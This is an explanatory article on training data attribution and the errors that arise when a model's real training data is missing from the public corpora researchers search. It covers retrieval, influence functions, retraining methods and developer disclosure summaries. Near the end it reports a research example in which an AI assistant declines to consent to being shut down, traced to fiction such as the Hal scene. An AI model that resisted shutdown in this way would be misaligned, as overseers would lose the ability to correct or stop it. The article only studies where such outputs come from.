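# Training data missing from public corpora, and the errors it causes in tracing model behavior

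## Tracing a model's behavior to a public corpus

Training data attribution means assigning responsibility for a language model's behavior to particular items in its training data. A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of a word), and it learns to do this from trillions of tokens of example text. The developers of most leading models do not publish that text, so outsiders who want to explain a model's behavior often search a public collection of web pages, papers and code instead, and hope that it resembles the real training data closely enough.

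The word "delve" shows how this happens. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) found that "delves" rose from 0.21 occurrences per million words in 2020 to 14.38 in 2024 in PubMed, a public database of biomedical abstracts. They had ChatGPT-3.5 write about 10,000 abstracts from summaries of real ones, and "delves" appeared 183 times per million words in the results. Twenty other words, including "intricate" and "underscores", followed the same pattern. These counts don't explain why the model uses the words so often.

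OpenAI has not released the model's training text, so Juzek and Ward could not check directly whether the model picked up its habit of using "delves" there. They instead counted words in PubMed, abstracts from the preprint server arXiv, a corpus consisting mostly of news, and Wikipedia, where "delves" appears between 0.3 and 3.2 times per million words. They took the gap between these rates and the model's as evidence against the training-data explanation, while granting that they did not know what the training data was. The inference is sensible for abstracts, news and encyclopedia articles, but much weaker for anything else OpenAI may have used, such as sample dialogues by paid writers.

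ChatGPT is the target model in this example, the model whose behavior needs explaining. It is also a closed-data model, meaning its training data is unpublished. (A model can be closed-data even if anyone can download its weights, the numbers that training adjusts.) The collections that Juzek and Ward searched served as a proxy corpus, public text that stands in for the unpublished data. Any training data OpenAI used that is not in those collections is hidden data.

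### What each stage of training consumes

Developers train a model in stages, each on a different kind of data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest public account of a recent model. It describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a research institute that publishes the data for every stage.

Training begins with pretraining, which adjusts the model's weights to make each next token in a very large body of text more probable. For Olmo 3, this text contained up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Many developers then add mid-training, which *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines as further training on a smaller, higher-quality mixture to improve targeted skills such as math and reasoning. Olmo 3's mid-training used 100 billion tokens, about 57 billion of them from sources that Ettinger and colleagues label as synthetic, meaning that a model wrote the text. A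 shorter stage on long documents follows. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text a user gives it and has had only limited training in answering questions as an assistant.

Everything after that is post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model still learns to predict the next token, but from prompts paired with good answers or, for models that reason at length before answering, with long worked solutions. Preference optimization uses preference data, which records which of two or more answers a person or a model judged better. A common method, direct preference optimization, makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training tries to raise the reward signal, a number assigned to each answer. The number may come from a system that predicts human ratings or from a program that checks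 whether a math answer is correct. The developer supplies prompts and a way of scoring answers, so there may be no written answer for the model to imitate.

The order of training stages varies a little. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) describes fine-tuning on reasoning traces, then fine-tuning on direct answers, then preference optimization, with no reinforcement learning in its preliminary version.

These stages differ enormously in size. In *OLMoTrace*, Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) count 4,611 billion tokens in the training data of an earlier Ai2 model, OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, of which only 1.6 billion, or less than 0.04 percent, belong to post-training. Post-training can still explain more than its size suggests, and the "delve" study contains some evidence of this. Juzek and Ward could not examine ChatGPT's internals, so they used Llama 2, for which Meta released both a base version and a chat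 version that had gone through post-training. They measured each version's entropy per word on human-written abstracts and on ChatGPT's rewritings of them, where lower entropy means the model found the text easier to predict. The base version scored slightly lower on the human text (1.616, against 1.633 on ChatGPT's), while the chat version scored lower on ChatGPT's text (0.886, against 1.051 on the human text).

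Both numbers fell, but the one for ChatGPT's prose fell by 0.18 more. This fits the idea that post-training instills a preference for that sort of writing. The same calculation on Juzek and Ward's figures for Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 gives extra drops of only 0.08 and 0.06, so the effect is in the same direction but less than half as large. Juzek and Ward also caution that some feature of ChatGPT's writing other than the 21 words could be responsible.

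### The public corpora

Most large public corpora draw heavily on Common Crawl, a collection of over 250 billion web pages that goes back to 2007. Developers almost always clean it before training on it. Ettinger and colleagues started with 252.6 billion documents, and filters for spam, length, repetition and language left 38.8 billion. Removing copies and near-copies reduced that to 9.7 billion, under 4 percent of the original. Two teams that clean the same crawl with different filters will therefore keep different text.

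The research group EleutherAI assembled the Pile in 2020 from 22 smaller collections of web pages, papers, code, books and other material. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) puts its size at 387 billion tokens. The Pile is the actual pretraining data for several open models, including GPT-J, GPT-NeoX and the Pythia family. It is a proxy corpus only when someone uses it to explain a different model.

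Dolma, with about 3.06 trillion tokens, imitates other developers' training data more deliberately. Soldaini and colleagues matched those developers' sources and methods as far as they were known, so that researchers could use Dolma to study closed models as well as open ones. They departed from known practices where openness required it. For example, they left out Books3, a collection of books that was part of the Pile and became the subject of copyright suits.

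Its successor, Dolma 3, exists in two main forms. The pool holds all the cleaned text, and the mix holds the text used to pretrain Olmo 3.

| Source | Dolma | Dolma 3 pool | Dolma 3 mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages from Common Crawl | 2,479B (81%) | 8,140B (87%) | 4,510B (76%) |
| Code | 411B (13%) | 137B (1.5%) | 409B (6.9%) |
| Academic papers and PDFs | 70B (2.3%) | 993B (11%) | 856B (14%) |
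| Web pages on mathematics | no separate source | 34B (0.4%) | 152B (2.6%) |
| Reddit | 89B (2.9%) | no separate source | no separate source |
| Project Gutenberg books | 6B (0.2%) | no separate source | no separate source |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 4.3B (0.1%) | 3.7B (0.04%) | 2.5B (0.04%) |
| Total tokens | 3,059B | 9,310B | 5,930B |

Frequencies in the pool differ from those in the data the model was trained on. Code makes up 1.5 percent of the pool and almost 7 percent of the mix, because Ettinger and colleagues repeated it. They also repeated the web pages that a quality filter rated highest, up to seven times, and discarded many of the lowest-rated ones. On its page for *Dolma 3 Pool*, Ai2 directs people who want the Olmo 3 training data to the mix. Neither the pool nor the mix contains everything a commercial developer might buy or write. Ai2 states, in launch text that the programmer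 Simon Willison quotes on his weblog, that it does not collect paywalled content.

### Four families of attribution

A researcher who has the corpus can search it for text that matches the model's output. OLMoTrace, which Ai2 offers alongside its own chatbot, takes each position in an answer and finds the longest run of tokens starting there that occurs word for word in the training data. Reading all 4.6 trillion tokens for each search would be far too slow, so Liu and colleagues build an index that sorts every position in the corpus alphabetically by the text that follows it. A program can look up where the rest of the answer would fall in that order, and one of the two neighboring entries always begins with the longest match.

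The program then discards runs that lie inside longer ones, cross the end of a sentence or break a word in half. It keeps about one of the remaining runs for every twenty tokens of the answer, choosing those whose tokens have the smallest combined probability, which favors long runs of uncommon words. It fetches up to ten documents for each run, picking at random if there are more, and merges overlaps. It then ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search-engine score for shared words, against the user's prompt and the whole answer. In a trial on 98 conversations, with answers averaging 458 tokens, the search and retrieval took about 4.5 seconds. A model acting as judge gave the top document an average relevance score of 1.82 on a scale from 0 to 3.

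The choice of corpus affects which sources a trace can find. When an Olmo model solved a problem from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, OLMoTrace found one line of the model's calculation word for word in a document from the post-training data. A search of web text alone would have missed that document.

In a newsletter, Ai2 (2025) describes the tool as tracing outputs "back to their source", but Liu and colleagues warn against reading a retrieved document as a cause of the output, or even as evidence for it. Their caution seems right, since a match shows only that the model could have learned the phrase there. They also state that the method needs the model's full training data. They consider it more useful for science than a feature of Google's Gemini app that shows similar Google Search results beside an answer, because those results are not identical to Gemini's training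 data.

Gradient-based methods try to get closer to what caused an output. A gradient gives, for each of the model's weights, how much the model's error on a given text would change if that weight moved slightly. If a small training step on one item would also make a certain output more likely, the item receives a high influence score, an estimate of how adding or removing it would change the output. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) explains the best-known version, the influence function, as a shortcut for deleting one item and training again. The shortcut still takes a lot of computation because it requires gradients for every candidate item, and Liu and colleagues regard it as intractable for trillions of tokens.

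It is also possible to run the experiment itself. A researcher trains the model many times on different subsets of the data and observes how its behavior changes. Deleting items one at a time would take far too many runs, so Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, use what the field calls a datamodel, a simple formula that predicts the result of training on any subset $D$:

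$$\hat{f}_z(D) = \sum_{i \in D} \tau(z)_i$$

Here $z$ is the test example, $\hat{f}_z(D)$ is the predicted error on it, and $\tau(z)_i$ is a fixed amount that training item $i$ contributes whenever it is present. One can estimate these amounts from many retrained models or, with less computation, from gradients, as Khaddaj and colleagues do. The linear datamodeling score, a common test for attribution scores of any kind, also relies on retraining. A researcher trains models on random subsets, ranks the subsets by how the resulting models actually behave, ranks them again by their summed attribution scores, and computes the correlation between the two rankings. A perfect method would score 1 and a useless one about 0. Scores are low in practice, and the best result Khaddaj and colleagues report on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled images, is roughly 0.21.

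The remaining family of methods needs the fewest resources. It compares how often a word or fact occurs in a corpus with how the model behaves, as Juzek and Ward did, and doesn't require access to the model's weights. Soldaini et al. cite Razeghi et al. and Kandpal et al. as evidence that models do better on tasks that resemble their pretraining data. Counts can reveal such a pattern across thousands of facts, but they are a poor way to identify a cause, because a fact that is common in one kind of text tends to be common in others too.

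### Replacing the model and replacing the data

All four families need a body of text, and two of them also need a model that the researcher can open or retrain. An outsider studying a closed-data model may have neither, and so may make two different substitutions. A surrogate model replaces the target model when someone has to compute gradients or retrain, and a proxy corpus replaces the training data. The two are easy to confuse because many researchers call the surrogate a "proxy model". Juzek and Ward made both substitutions in one study. They used Llama 2 in place of ChatGPT, and text from PubMed, arXiv, news and Wikipedia in place of OpenAI's training data.

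The evidence for surrogate models is fairly encouraging. Khaddaj and colleagues trained small and large language models on ten different selections of text and compared their errors on six test sets. The errors of models with 57 million parameters (weights) mostly tracked those of models with 760 million, though the smaller models took 1/175 of the computing to train. With models that took 1/370 of the computing, the match became poor on two of the six test sets, both question-answering sets. But the small and large models in each comparison learned from the same kind of text, and the researchers knew what it was, so the result doesn't support substituting a different corpus for the large model's training data.

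Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, take up the outsider's position directly. They set out five situations in which the target model itself is out of reach:

- The outsider knows the model's general architecture and can send it queries, as with GPT-3.
- The outsider knows the architecture but cannot query the model.
- The outsider can query the model but does not know its architecture, as with the music generator of Suno AI.
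- The outsider has no access of any kind.
- The outsider knows the full configuration but has no trained model, perhaps because training one would cost too much.

For the first four situations, Zhang and colleagues trained surrogates on the target's own dataset, computed attribution scores with TRAK, a gradient-based method, and tested the scores against 50 retrained copies of the target. When the target was GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, a surrogate with the same design reached a linear datamodeling score of 0.169. A surrogate with a third fewer parameters reached 0.165, and one with 3 percent of the parameters reached 0.104. Architecture mattered more than size. When the target was ResNet-9, a small image classifier, a surrogate with the same design scored 0.324, while a much simpler kind of network scored 0.052. Also training the surrogate to copy the target's outputs, a form of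 distillation, made little difference. In the fifth situation, even untrained networks gave scores better than chance.

These experiments are small, with about 5,000 training items each, and even a perfect guess at GPT-2's design gave a weak correlation. Still, they suggest that an outsider who knows a model's rough design can recover much of what full access would provide.

In all five situations, however, the outsider has the complete training set. Zhang and colleagues write that missing data "will largely (and more severely) break the data attribution task definition". They define an attribution method as one that takes a training set and returns one score for each item in it, so an item outside the set cannot receive a score. They leave the case of missing data aside, noting that the more usual task when the data is unavailable is membership inference, which tests whether a given text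 was in the training data.

They defend this choice partly by citing trends in the law. The European Union's AI Act asks providers of general-purpose models to publish detailed summaries of their training data, and bills in the United States would require companies to notify government bodies about their sources. Outsiders could use such disclosures to learn what kinds of data are missing from a proxy corpus. They still would not have the documents, though, and none of the four families can search documents the researcher does not have.

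## What it means for training data to be missing from public corpora

Hidden data can be missing from a proxy corpus for several reasons, and some are much easier to fix than others. One way to sort them is to take a single training document and ask where else its wording exists, ignoring changes in layout. There are five possibilities:

- No public copy exists, and no public text quotes or describes the document. Most private conversations with a chatbot are like this.
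- No public copy exists, but quotations, summaries or reviews do. A web corpus may hold hundreds of pages about a recent novel and none of its chapters.
- The document was on the web when the developer trained the model, but the people who built the corpus did not collect it or filtered it out.
- The document was public as part of a downloadable dataset, and corpora built from web pages do not include that dataset. Open collections of rated answers and chatbot dialogues often fall here.
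- The document reached the web only after the developer had trained the model on a private copy. A company might release its old source code, for example.

A researcher can retrieve a filtered page from the raw crawl, or download an open dataset and add it to the search. If only quotations from a document and reviews of it are public, one of them may serve as a stand-in, a public text with the same relevant content as the missing document. A researcher cannot access a document that has no public trace.

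Late publication is the easiest of these to misread. A reader would normally rule out a text first published in 2026 as a source for a model trained in 2025, but would be wrong if the developer had trained on a private copy. A reader could also make the opposite mistake and count a text as a source when the model itself wrote it after release.

### What corpus builders leave out

Even the largest public crawl is incomplete. The nonprofit Common Crawl describes its archive as "samples of the public Internet". Its crawler also truncates long files, keeping only the first 1 MiB (about a million characters of English) until March 2025 and the first 5 MiB since, according to an erratum to *Setting the Record Straight*, by Skrenta (2025), who directs the Common Crawl Foundation. If a long book or a large dataset is posted as one file, the archive omits everything past the limit.

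Corpus builders then discard most of what the crawl collected. For Dolma, Soldaini and colleagues used 25 of the 97 crawl snapshots available in February 2024, the latest from 2023, because those gave them as much text as they wanted. Keeping only pages in English removed 61.7 percent of the data by size. They also removed paragraphs that recur across many pages, which left 27.7 of the original 175.1 terabytes. Many of those paragraphs were headers and menus, but other filters remove real content. One drops any paragraph that does not end in punctuation, so a list of song titles or a run of casual chat messages could disappear. Two more drop sentences that a classifier marks as hateful or sexual.

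These choices can hide the source of a behavior even when the source is on the open web. A language model's vocabulary, the fixed list of tokens it can read and write, is one example. Developers usually build the list by starting from single bytes and repeatedly merging the most frequent neighboring pair into a new token, so a long phrase becomes a single token only if it was common in the text they used. In *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) classed 773 of the tokens in GPT-4o's vocabulary with more than two Chinese characters, or 46.6 percent, as polluted. Most of these come from advertising for gambling and pornography.

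They also estimated how common such text was by building vocabularies from public corpora, measuring how a token's position in the vocabulary relates to its frequency, and applying that relation to GPT-4o. By their estimate, web pages related to a single adult film performer made up about 0.5 percent of the model's Chinese pretraining data. Nobody outside OpenAI can check this figure, but similar text is easy to find in public data. The same team estimated that 2 to 3 percent of the Chinese content in mC4, an open multilingual corpus made from web crawls, is polluted. Dolma should contain very little of this text because it keeps only English pages and filters out sexual content. A researcher who searched only Dolma might conclude that the source was private.

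### Paywalled news, pirated books and chatbot answers

Public crawls generally contain at least some data from categories that people often assume are missing entirely, such as subscription journalism or chatbot conversations.

A paywall is poor evidence that an article is missing from a crawl. According to PPC Land, a marketing trade site, Alex Reisner reported in *The Atlantic* in November 2025 that Common Crawl holds millions of paywalled articles from major news organizations. Skrenta, of Common Crawl, replied the same day that its crawler does not log in to websites, go behind paywalls or evade restrictions. Both accounts could be accurate, because some news sites send the full article to every visitor and use a script in the browser to hide it. A crawler that does not run the script receives the whole text.

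Failing to find an article through Common Crawl's search tools is also poor evidence that the archive lacks it. Skrenta says the foundation cannot edit its archive files after publication. When a publisher asks it to remove pages, it leaves them out of later crawls and blocks access to the old copies through its public tools and indexes. He adds that a "no captures" result does not show what the archive contains. A researcher would have to read the archive files to be sure. The gap between old and new crawls is also likely to grow. A group of 20 publishers, including CNN, NBC and USA Today, has opted out, as Bloomberg Law reported in *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026), and wants its existing pages removed as well.

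Books have also moved in and out of public corpora. Meta trained its first LLaMA models partly on Books3, a collection of pirated books in the Pile that Dolma omits. Books3 was later the target of a takedown, so its books are public data for a researcher with an old copy of the Pile but hidden from one who uses Dolma.

People post chatbot answers on the web. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes a disclosure in which the Chinese developer DeepSeek states that some of the web pages it crawled contain many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that its base model may have learned from them indirectly. This complicates any claim that DeepSeek deliberately trained on those answers. DeepSeek does not say what proportion of its pages contain them, and crawled pages have no label identifying model-written text. A corpus's date is a rough guide to how much chatbot text it could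 contain. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so Dolma's web pages, all from 2023 or earlier, can include only its first months of output. Common Crawl's September 2026 crawl, with 2.17 billion pages, can also include later output.

A researcher has to check whether particular news articles, books or chatbot answers appear in particular snapshots before calling them hidden. It is safer to call a whole category of data hidden when its value lies in something that web pages do not record. Both answers in a preference record might be on the web, but the judgment between them is public only if someone publishes the record. Coding sessions in a private product and exercises that a developer commissions from specialists are also usually absent from crawls, because nobody had a reason to post them.

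### How much public text surrounds a missing document

When only secondhand accounts of a document are public, their number depends heavily on the document's age. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) collected 16,501 medical questions from the Cochrane Collaboration's systematic reviews, papers that combine all the studies on one question, dated from 2000 to January 2024. They searched Dolma for the title of every review and found that the average number of matches falls almost steadily from the oldest reviews to the newest. Older reviews have had longer to spread through news stories, websites and later papers. Part of the drop for the newest reviews may reflect when Dolma's builders stopped collecting text.

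A title search counts copies of a review together with pages that only cite it. Dolma almost certainly contains these reviews, since it includes a large collection of academic papers, but the pattern would probably be similar for a missing book or report. A document from 2005 may have dozens of usable substitutes, while one from last year may have none.

Stand-ins can also preserve an outdated version. For 512 of the questions, Cochrane's reviewers had changed their conclusion. The eight models that Vladika and colleagues tested gave the outdated answer 32 to 41 percent of the time. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that this is partly because older mentions outnumber newer ones.

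### What developers disclose

Developers publish some information about the kinds of data they use. The AI Act has required providers to publish summaries of their training data since August 2025, using a European Commission template, and the Commission has been able to enforce the rule since August 2, 2026. Providers of models already on the market before the rule took effect have until August 2027 to comply.

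Providers report the size of each type of data in one of three broad bands and describe their sources under fixed headings. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the template requires less detail for some sources than for others to protect trade secrets. Licensed data is among the sources that require less detail, according to the law firm Slaughter and May.

The table compares two of these documents, OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.

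| Type of source | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | Common Crawl; others by general type only | Common Crawl; "specialized datasets" from platforms like GitHub and Hugging Face |
| Licensed content | Partnerships that may include unpublished "archives and metadata" | Yes, text and images |
| Other private datasets | Yes, from unnamed third parties | Yes, from unnamed third parties |
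| User data | ChatGPT and Codex, subject to settings and opt-outs | Chats and coding sessions, where users allow it or send feedback |
| Synthetic data | From GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and unnamed other models | From unnamed language, speech and vision models |
| Other sources | Data made by OpenAI and its vendors, including examples of professional work | "acquired physical texts" |
| Preference data | No mention | "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning" |

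OpenAI does not mention preference data but may have used it, since the template has no separate heading for it and the data from vendors could include ratings. Other documents sometimes fill such gaps. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude 4 listed data from "data-labeling services and paid contractors", according to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*. The Opus 5 summary has no such entry. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* reproduces a statement by Google that its post-training data includes "human preference and tool-use data". Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers the whole Gemini 3 Pro family in a single document, so it cannot show how the models in that family differ.

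These disclosures help establish that a kind of hidden data exists. For instance, they confirm that OpenAI and Anthropic both train on user conversations, few of which would appear in any crawl. But neither company gives the titles of any licensed works, the amount of text from any source, or its weight in the training mix. Both report more than 10 trillion tokens of text, which is the top band. Maynard points out in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* that SmolLM3, an open model with only 3 billion parameters, is in the same band. He also notes that nobody audits the answers, and that a company with one licensed dataset ticks the same box as one that trains mostly on licensed text.

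Even the public part of the training data is hard to reconstruct. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin had evaluated 38 public summaries of training data by early August 2026. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), AIAL reports that most providers name Common Crawl without giving the version, and that none lists the websites it crawled, although the template asks for domains. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether a given page was in the training data, or which Common Crawl snapshot would be the best proxy corpus.

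As recently as March 2026, OpenAI, Google and xAI had published no summaries, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026). More have appeared since, and AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* now counts 80, along with another 46 models that seem to need a summary but lack one. AIAL grades each summary for transparency and usefulness, using the method in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). GPT-6 Astra received a C+ and a D+, Gemini 3 Pro a C+ and a C, and DeepSeek-V4 a D+ for both. Claude Opus 5 received a C and a D+, and its summary's section on public data sources scored only 18 out of 100 for completeness in AIAL's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The French developer Pleias earned an A+ on both measures for two of its models, so providers can disclose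 more within the template if they want to.

California's AB 2013, in force since January 1, 2026, has so far added little to what is publicly known about training data. The law requires "high-level" information about the data but does not define the term, as Crowell & Moring noted in *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published statements by the deadline, while xAI sued the state's attorney general, according to the legal news site Mondaq. The early statements from OpenAI and Anthropic are broad and do not describe individual datasets, PYMNTS reported in *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026). The law firm Goodwin (2026) expects other developers to model their statements on these.

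### Why a small share of the data can matter

The missing weights are a serious gap, because a source's size says little about its influence. One reason is repetition. If source $i$ contains $n_i$ tokens and the developer trains on it $r_i$ times, its share of what the model reads is

$$\frac{r_i n_i}{\sum_j r_j n_j}$$

Suppose a developer has 10 billion tokens of licensed books in a mix of 6 trillion. If the model trains on the books once, they make up 0.17 percent of the total. Seven passes raise their share to about 1.2 percent, and seven is the most that Ettinger and colleagues gave any web page in Olmo 3. Vladika and colleagues cite earlier work that links the number of times a text appears in training to how well a model memorizes it, so the model is also more likely to reproduce repeated passages word for word.

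The order of training probably also matters. Later stages adjust weights that pretraining has already set, and little or no training follows to undo the changes. Post-training examples also resemble the situations in which people use the model, and they tend to change the model in the same way. A few million examples of one answering style can therefore change how a model writes, even though they are a tiny fraction of its data.

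Direct evidence for this is hard to find. Vladika and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o rarely named a specific study in its medical answers and more often used phrases like "studies have shown". They attribute this to its final training on preferences, but did not test that explanation.

GPT-4o correctly explained 88.0 percent of ordinary long Chinese tokens but only 43.7 percent of polluted ones. When asked to repeat tokens, it succeeded 96.0 percent of the time with ordinary ones and 54.2 percent of the time with polluted ones. Zhang, Wang and colleagues suggest that the polluted phrases were common in pretraining but absent from later stages, which left the model unable to use them properly. If so, heavy exposure early in training would not be enough for a model to learn to use a phrase. The results would also fit if OpenAI built the vocabulary from uncleaned text and then filtered out pages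 containing the phrases before training, in which case the model hardly saw them at any stage.

The table below covers the five kinds of data that developers most often withhold, with an example of each way each kind can be missing. Where the table lists private code or a private record as public, someone has leaked, released or described it.

| Kind of data | No public trace | Only quotations or summaries public | On the web but left out of the corpus | In a separate public dataset | Public only after training |
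|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed books and news | Unpublished archive material and metadata | A book known through its reviews | Articles from publishers that opted out of the crawl | A book collection such as Books3, before its takedown | A newspaper archive opened later |
| Private code | A company's internal repository | Snippets in manuals and forum posts | Leaked files that a filter removed | A licensed code collection that its owner also shares | A product whose owner later releases the code |
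| Preference data | Ratings by a developer's own contractors | Sample comparisons in a research paper | Ratings on a web page that a filter removed | Open sets of rated answers | Ratings released after the model |
| Model-written training text | Exercises generated inside the company | Examples quoted in a technical report | Generated pages that a quality filter removed | Open synthetic datasets | Generated text released after the model |
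| Outputs of other developers' models | Answers collected privately through a paid service | Excerpts in news stories | Posted answers newer than the corpus | Open dialogue sets | Conversations that users post later |

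## Why attribution names a public text when the real source is missing

Suppose a developer trains a model on a licensed textbook, and the model later repeats an unusual explanation from it. A researcher who searches Dolma for the source will not find the textbook, but the search will still return a ranked list with some document at the top. Attribution methods score only the items a researcher gives them, so the results don't show that the real source is missing. The methods credit public text instead, and how this happens differs between families of methods.

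### Retrieval and look-alike documents

Search engines rank documents by how closely they resemble the query. BM25, for example, adds up a score for each word that a document shares with the query, and rare words count for more. The total depends on the query's length and on how rare its words are in that corpus, so no fixed score separates plausible sources from implausible ones. OLMoTrace returns only word-for-word matches, but almost any English sentence shares some runs of words with a corpus of trillions of tokens.

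In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) tested how well resemblance identifies a known source. They had three language models write 3,537 encyclopedia-style articles about invented people, places and things, then further trained nine open models on these articles and on rewritten versions of them. For each article they also made an "anti-document", which keeps the topic, name, style and much of the wording but deletes or changes the key facts. They asked the models five short questions about each article and had every attribution method rank the documents for each answer.

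The best ordinary retrieval method put a correct document in its top ten for an average of 37.3 percent of the questions. That figure is generous, because Li and colleagues picked the best of eleven methods separately for each model and each style of question. The average was 55.7 percent on plainly worded questions and 12.0 percent on indirect ones. Li and colleagues also trained a small network to separate real sources from look-alikes, which averaged 52.2 percent overall, with 77.2 percent on plain questions and 17.7 percent on indirect ones. But they trained it on answers whose sources they knew, and an outsider has no such examples for hidden documents.

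In all of these tests, the right document was among the candidates. Without it and its paraphrases, the anti-document would often be the closest match left. A researcher reading it would see the right name, the right topic and much of the right wording. The models had also trained on the anti-documents, so confirming that a document was in the training data would not show that it was the source. Li and colleagues describe a high rank as "evidence of source support within the candidate corpus" and warn against treating it as proof of cause.

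### Influence scores when the source is not in the index

Influence scores draw on the model as well as the text, so one might expect them to expose a missing source. They don't, and the formula shows why. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, define the influence of a text $z_m$ on some measurable output $f$, such as the log-probability of a particular answer, as

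$$\mathcal{I}_f(z_m) = -\nabla_\theta f(\theta^\star)^\top \, \mathbf{H}^{-1} \, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z_m, \theta^\star)$$

The last factor is the gradient of the model's error $\mathcal{L}$ on the text. A training step moves the weights against that gradient, hence the minus sign. The Hessian, $\mathbf{H}$, measures how sharply the error on the whole training set curves around the trained weights $\theta^\star$. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks the step in directions where a small move would greatly worsen the model's performance on other data. The first factor, the query's gradient, converts the shift in the weights into a change in the output.

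*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) introduced a version called TrackStar, which corrects both gradients for curvature and then scales each to length 1. The score is the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 1 when the gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Imagine a model with only two weights, and suppose the gradients have already had their correction for curvature. The query's gradient is (1, 0.2), and a hidden training item has the gradient (0.9, 0.3). Their cosine is

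$$\frac{1 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.3}{\sqrt{1^2 + 0.2^2}\,\sqrt{0.9^2 + 0.3^2}} = \frac{0.96}{0.967} \approx 0.99$$

The same calculation for two public items gives lower scores:

| Item | Gradient | Score | Rank with the hidden item | Rank without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden item | (0.9, 0.3) | 0.99 | 1 | not in the index |
| Public item A | (0.5, 0.8) | 0.69 | 2 | 1 |
| Public item B | (0.1, 1) | 0.29 | 3 | 2 |

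Leaving the hidden item out of the index does not change the model's weights, which still reflect its effect. The query's gradient, A's gradient and the score between them therefore stay the same, but A's rank changes. If the researcher converts the scores into shares of credit, A's share also doubles from 35 to 70 percent. In practice, an outsider must also estimate the curvature from the proxy corpus, which can raise or lower the public items' scores but cannot put the hidden item back on the list.

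A score of 0.69 for a document that the model never trained on is a prediction that training on it would make the answer more likely. Grosse and colleagues derive their formula by working out how the trained weights would change if someone added a text to the training set. With $N$ items in the set, adding a copy gives the text an extra weight of $1/N$, and removing one corresponds to $-1/N$. The removal reading applies only to a text that is already in the set. A high score for an unseen document is therefore useful for choosing future training data, but it does not explain how the model came to give the answer.

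The score can even favor text that the model has not seen. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that, with the usual measure of error, the gradient for each token contains the factor $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model already gives that token. The factor is 0.01 for a learned sentence in which the model predicts every token with 99 percent confidence, and 0.5 for an unfamiliar paraphrase that it predicts with 50 percent confidence. The paraphrase might therefore rank higher even if a researcher had the hidden source as well. Scaling gradients to length 1 corrects for this when the factor is the same throughout a document, but not when it is small only in the sentence that matters.

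In a well-known example, Grosse and colleagues took a dialogue in which an AI assistant declines to consent to being shut down, and looked for the training passages that most influenced it in a 52-billion-parameter model. The top two were a science-fiction scene in which a spacecraft's computer, Hal, learns that the crew has to leave, and a story about a man close to death in a desert. The assistant was a fine-tuned model, but the researchers calculated influence using pretrained models and searched only a fraction of the pretraining text, so no example from the assistant's fine-tuning could appear on the list.

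Grosse and colleagues state both limits. They conclude that this kind of role-playing mostly imitates similar passages in the training set. That is plausible for a pretrained model, but the list cannot show how much of the assistant's answer came from such fiction rather than from fine-tuning.

### Sharing out a fixed total

Other methods start with a total and divide it among the sources. The best-known rule for doing so is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory. Zhang and colleagues class Shapley estimators with the methods that retrain a model on many subsets of the data. The rule puts the $n$ sources in every possible order, adds them one at a time, records how much the result changes when each source joins, and averages those changes:

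$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\left[v(S_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\}) - v(S_i^{\pi})\right]$$

Here $v(S)$ is the strength of the behavior in a model trained on the set $S$, and $S_i^{\pi}$ is the set of sources that come before source $i$ in the order $\pi$. The shares always add up to the difference in the behavior's strength between a model trained on all the sources and one trained on none.

Suppose a model scores 10 on a measure of some behavior. Hidden data supplies 8 of those points, and two public sources, A and B, supply 1 each. With all three in the calculation, the Shapley values are 8, 1 and 1. If a developer keeps the hidden data in every training run, the baseline score is 8, and A and B still get 1 each of the remaining 2 points.

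Outsiders don't have that baseline. They can train surrogates on A alone and on B alone, each of which scores 1, and they can measure the target, which scores 10. If they treat the target as a model trained on A and B, then A adds 1 when it comes first and 9 when it comes second. Its average is 5, and so is B's. These shares add up to 10, as they should, so outsiders can't tell from the total that four-fifths of the credit belongs elsewhere.

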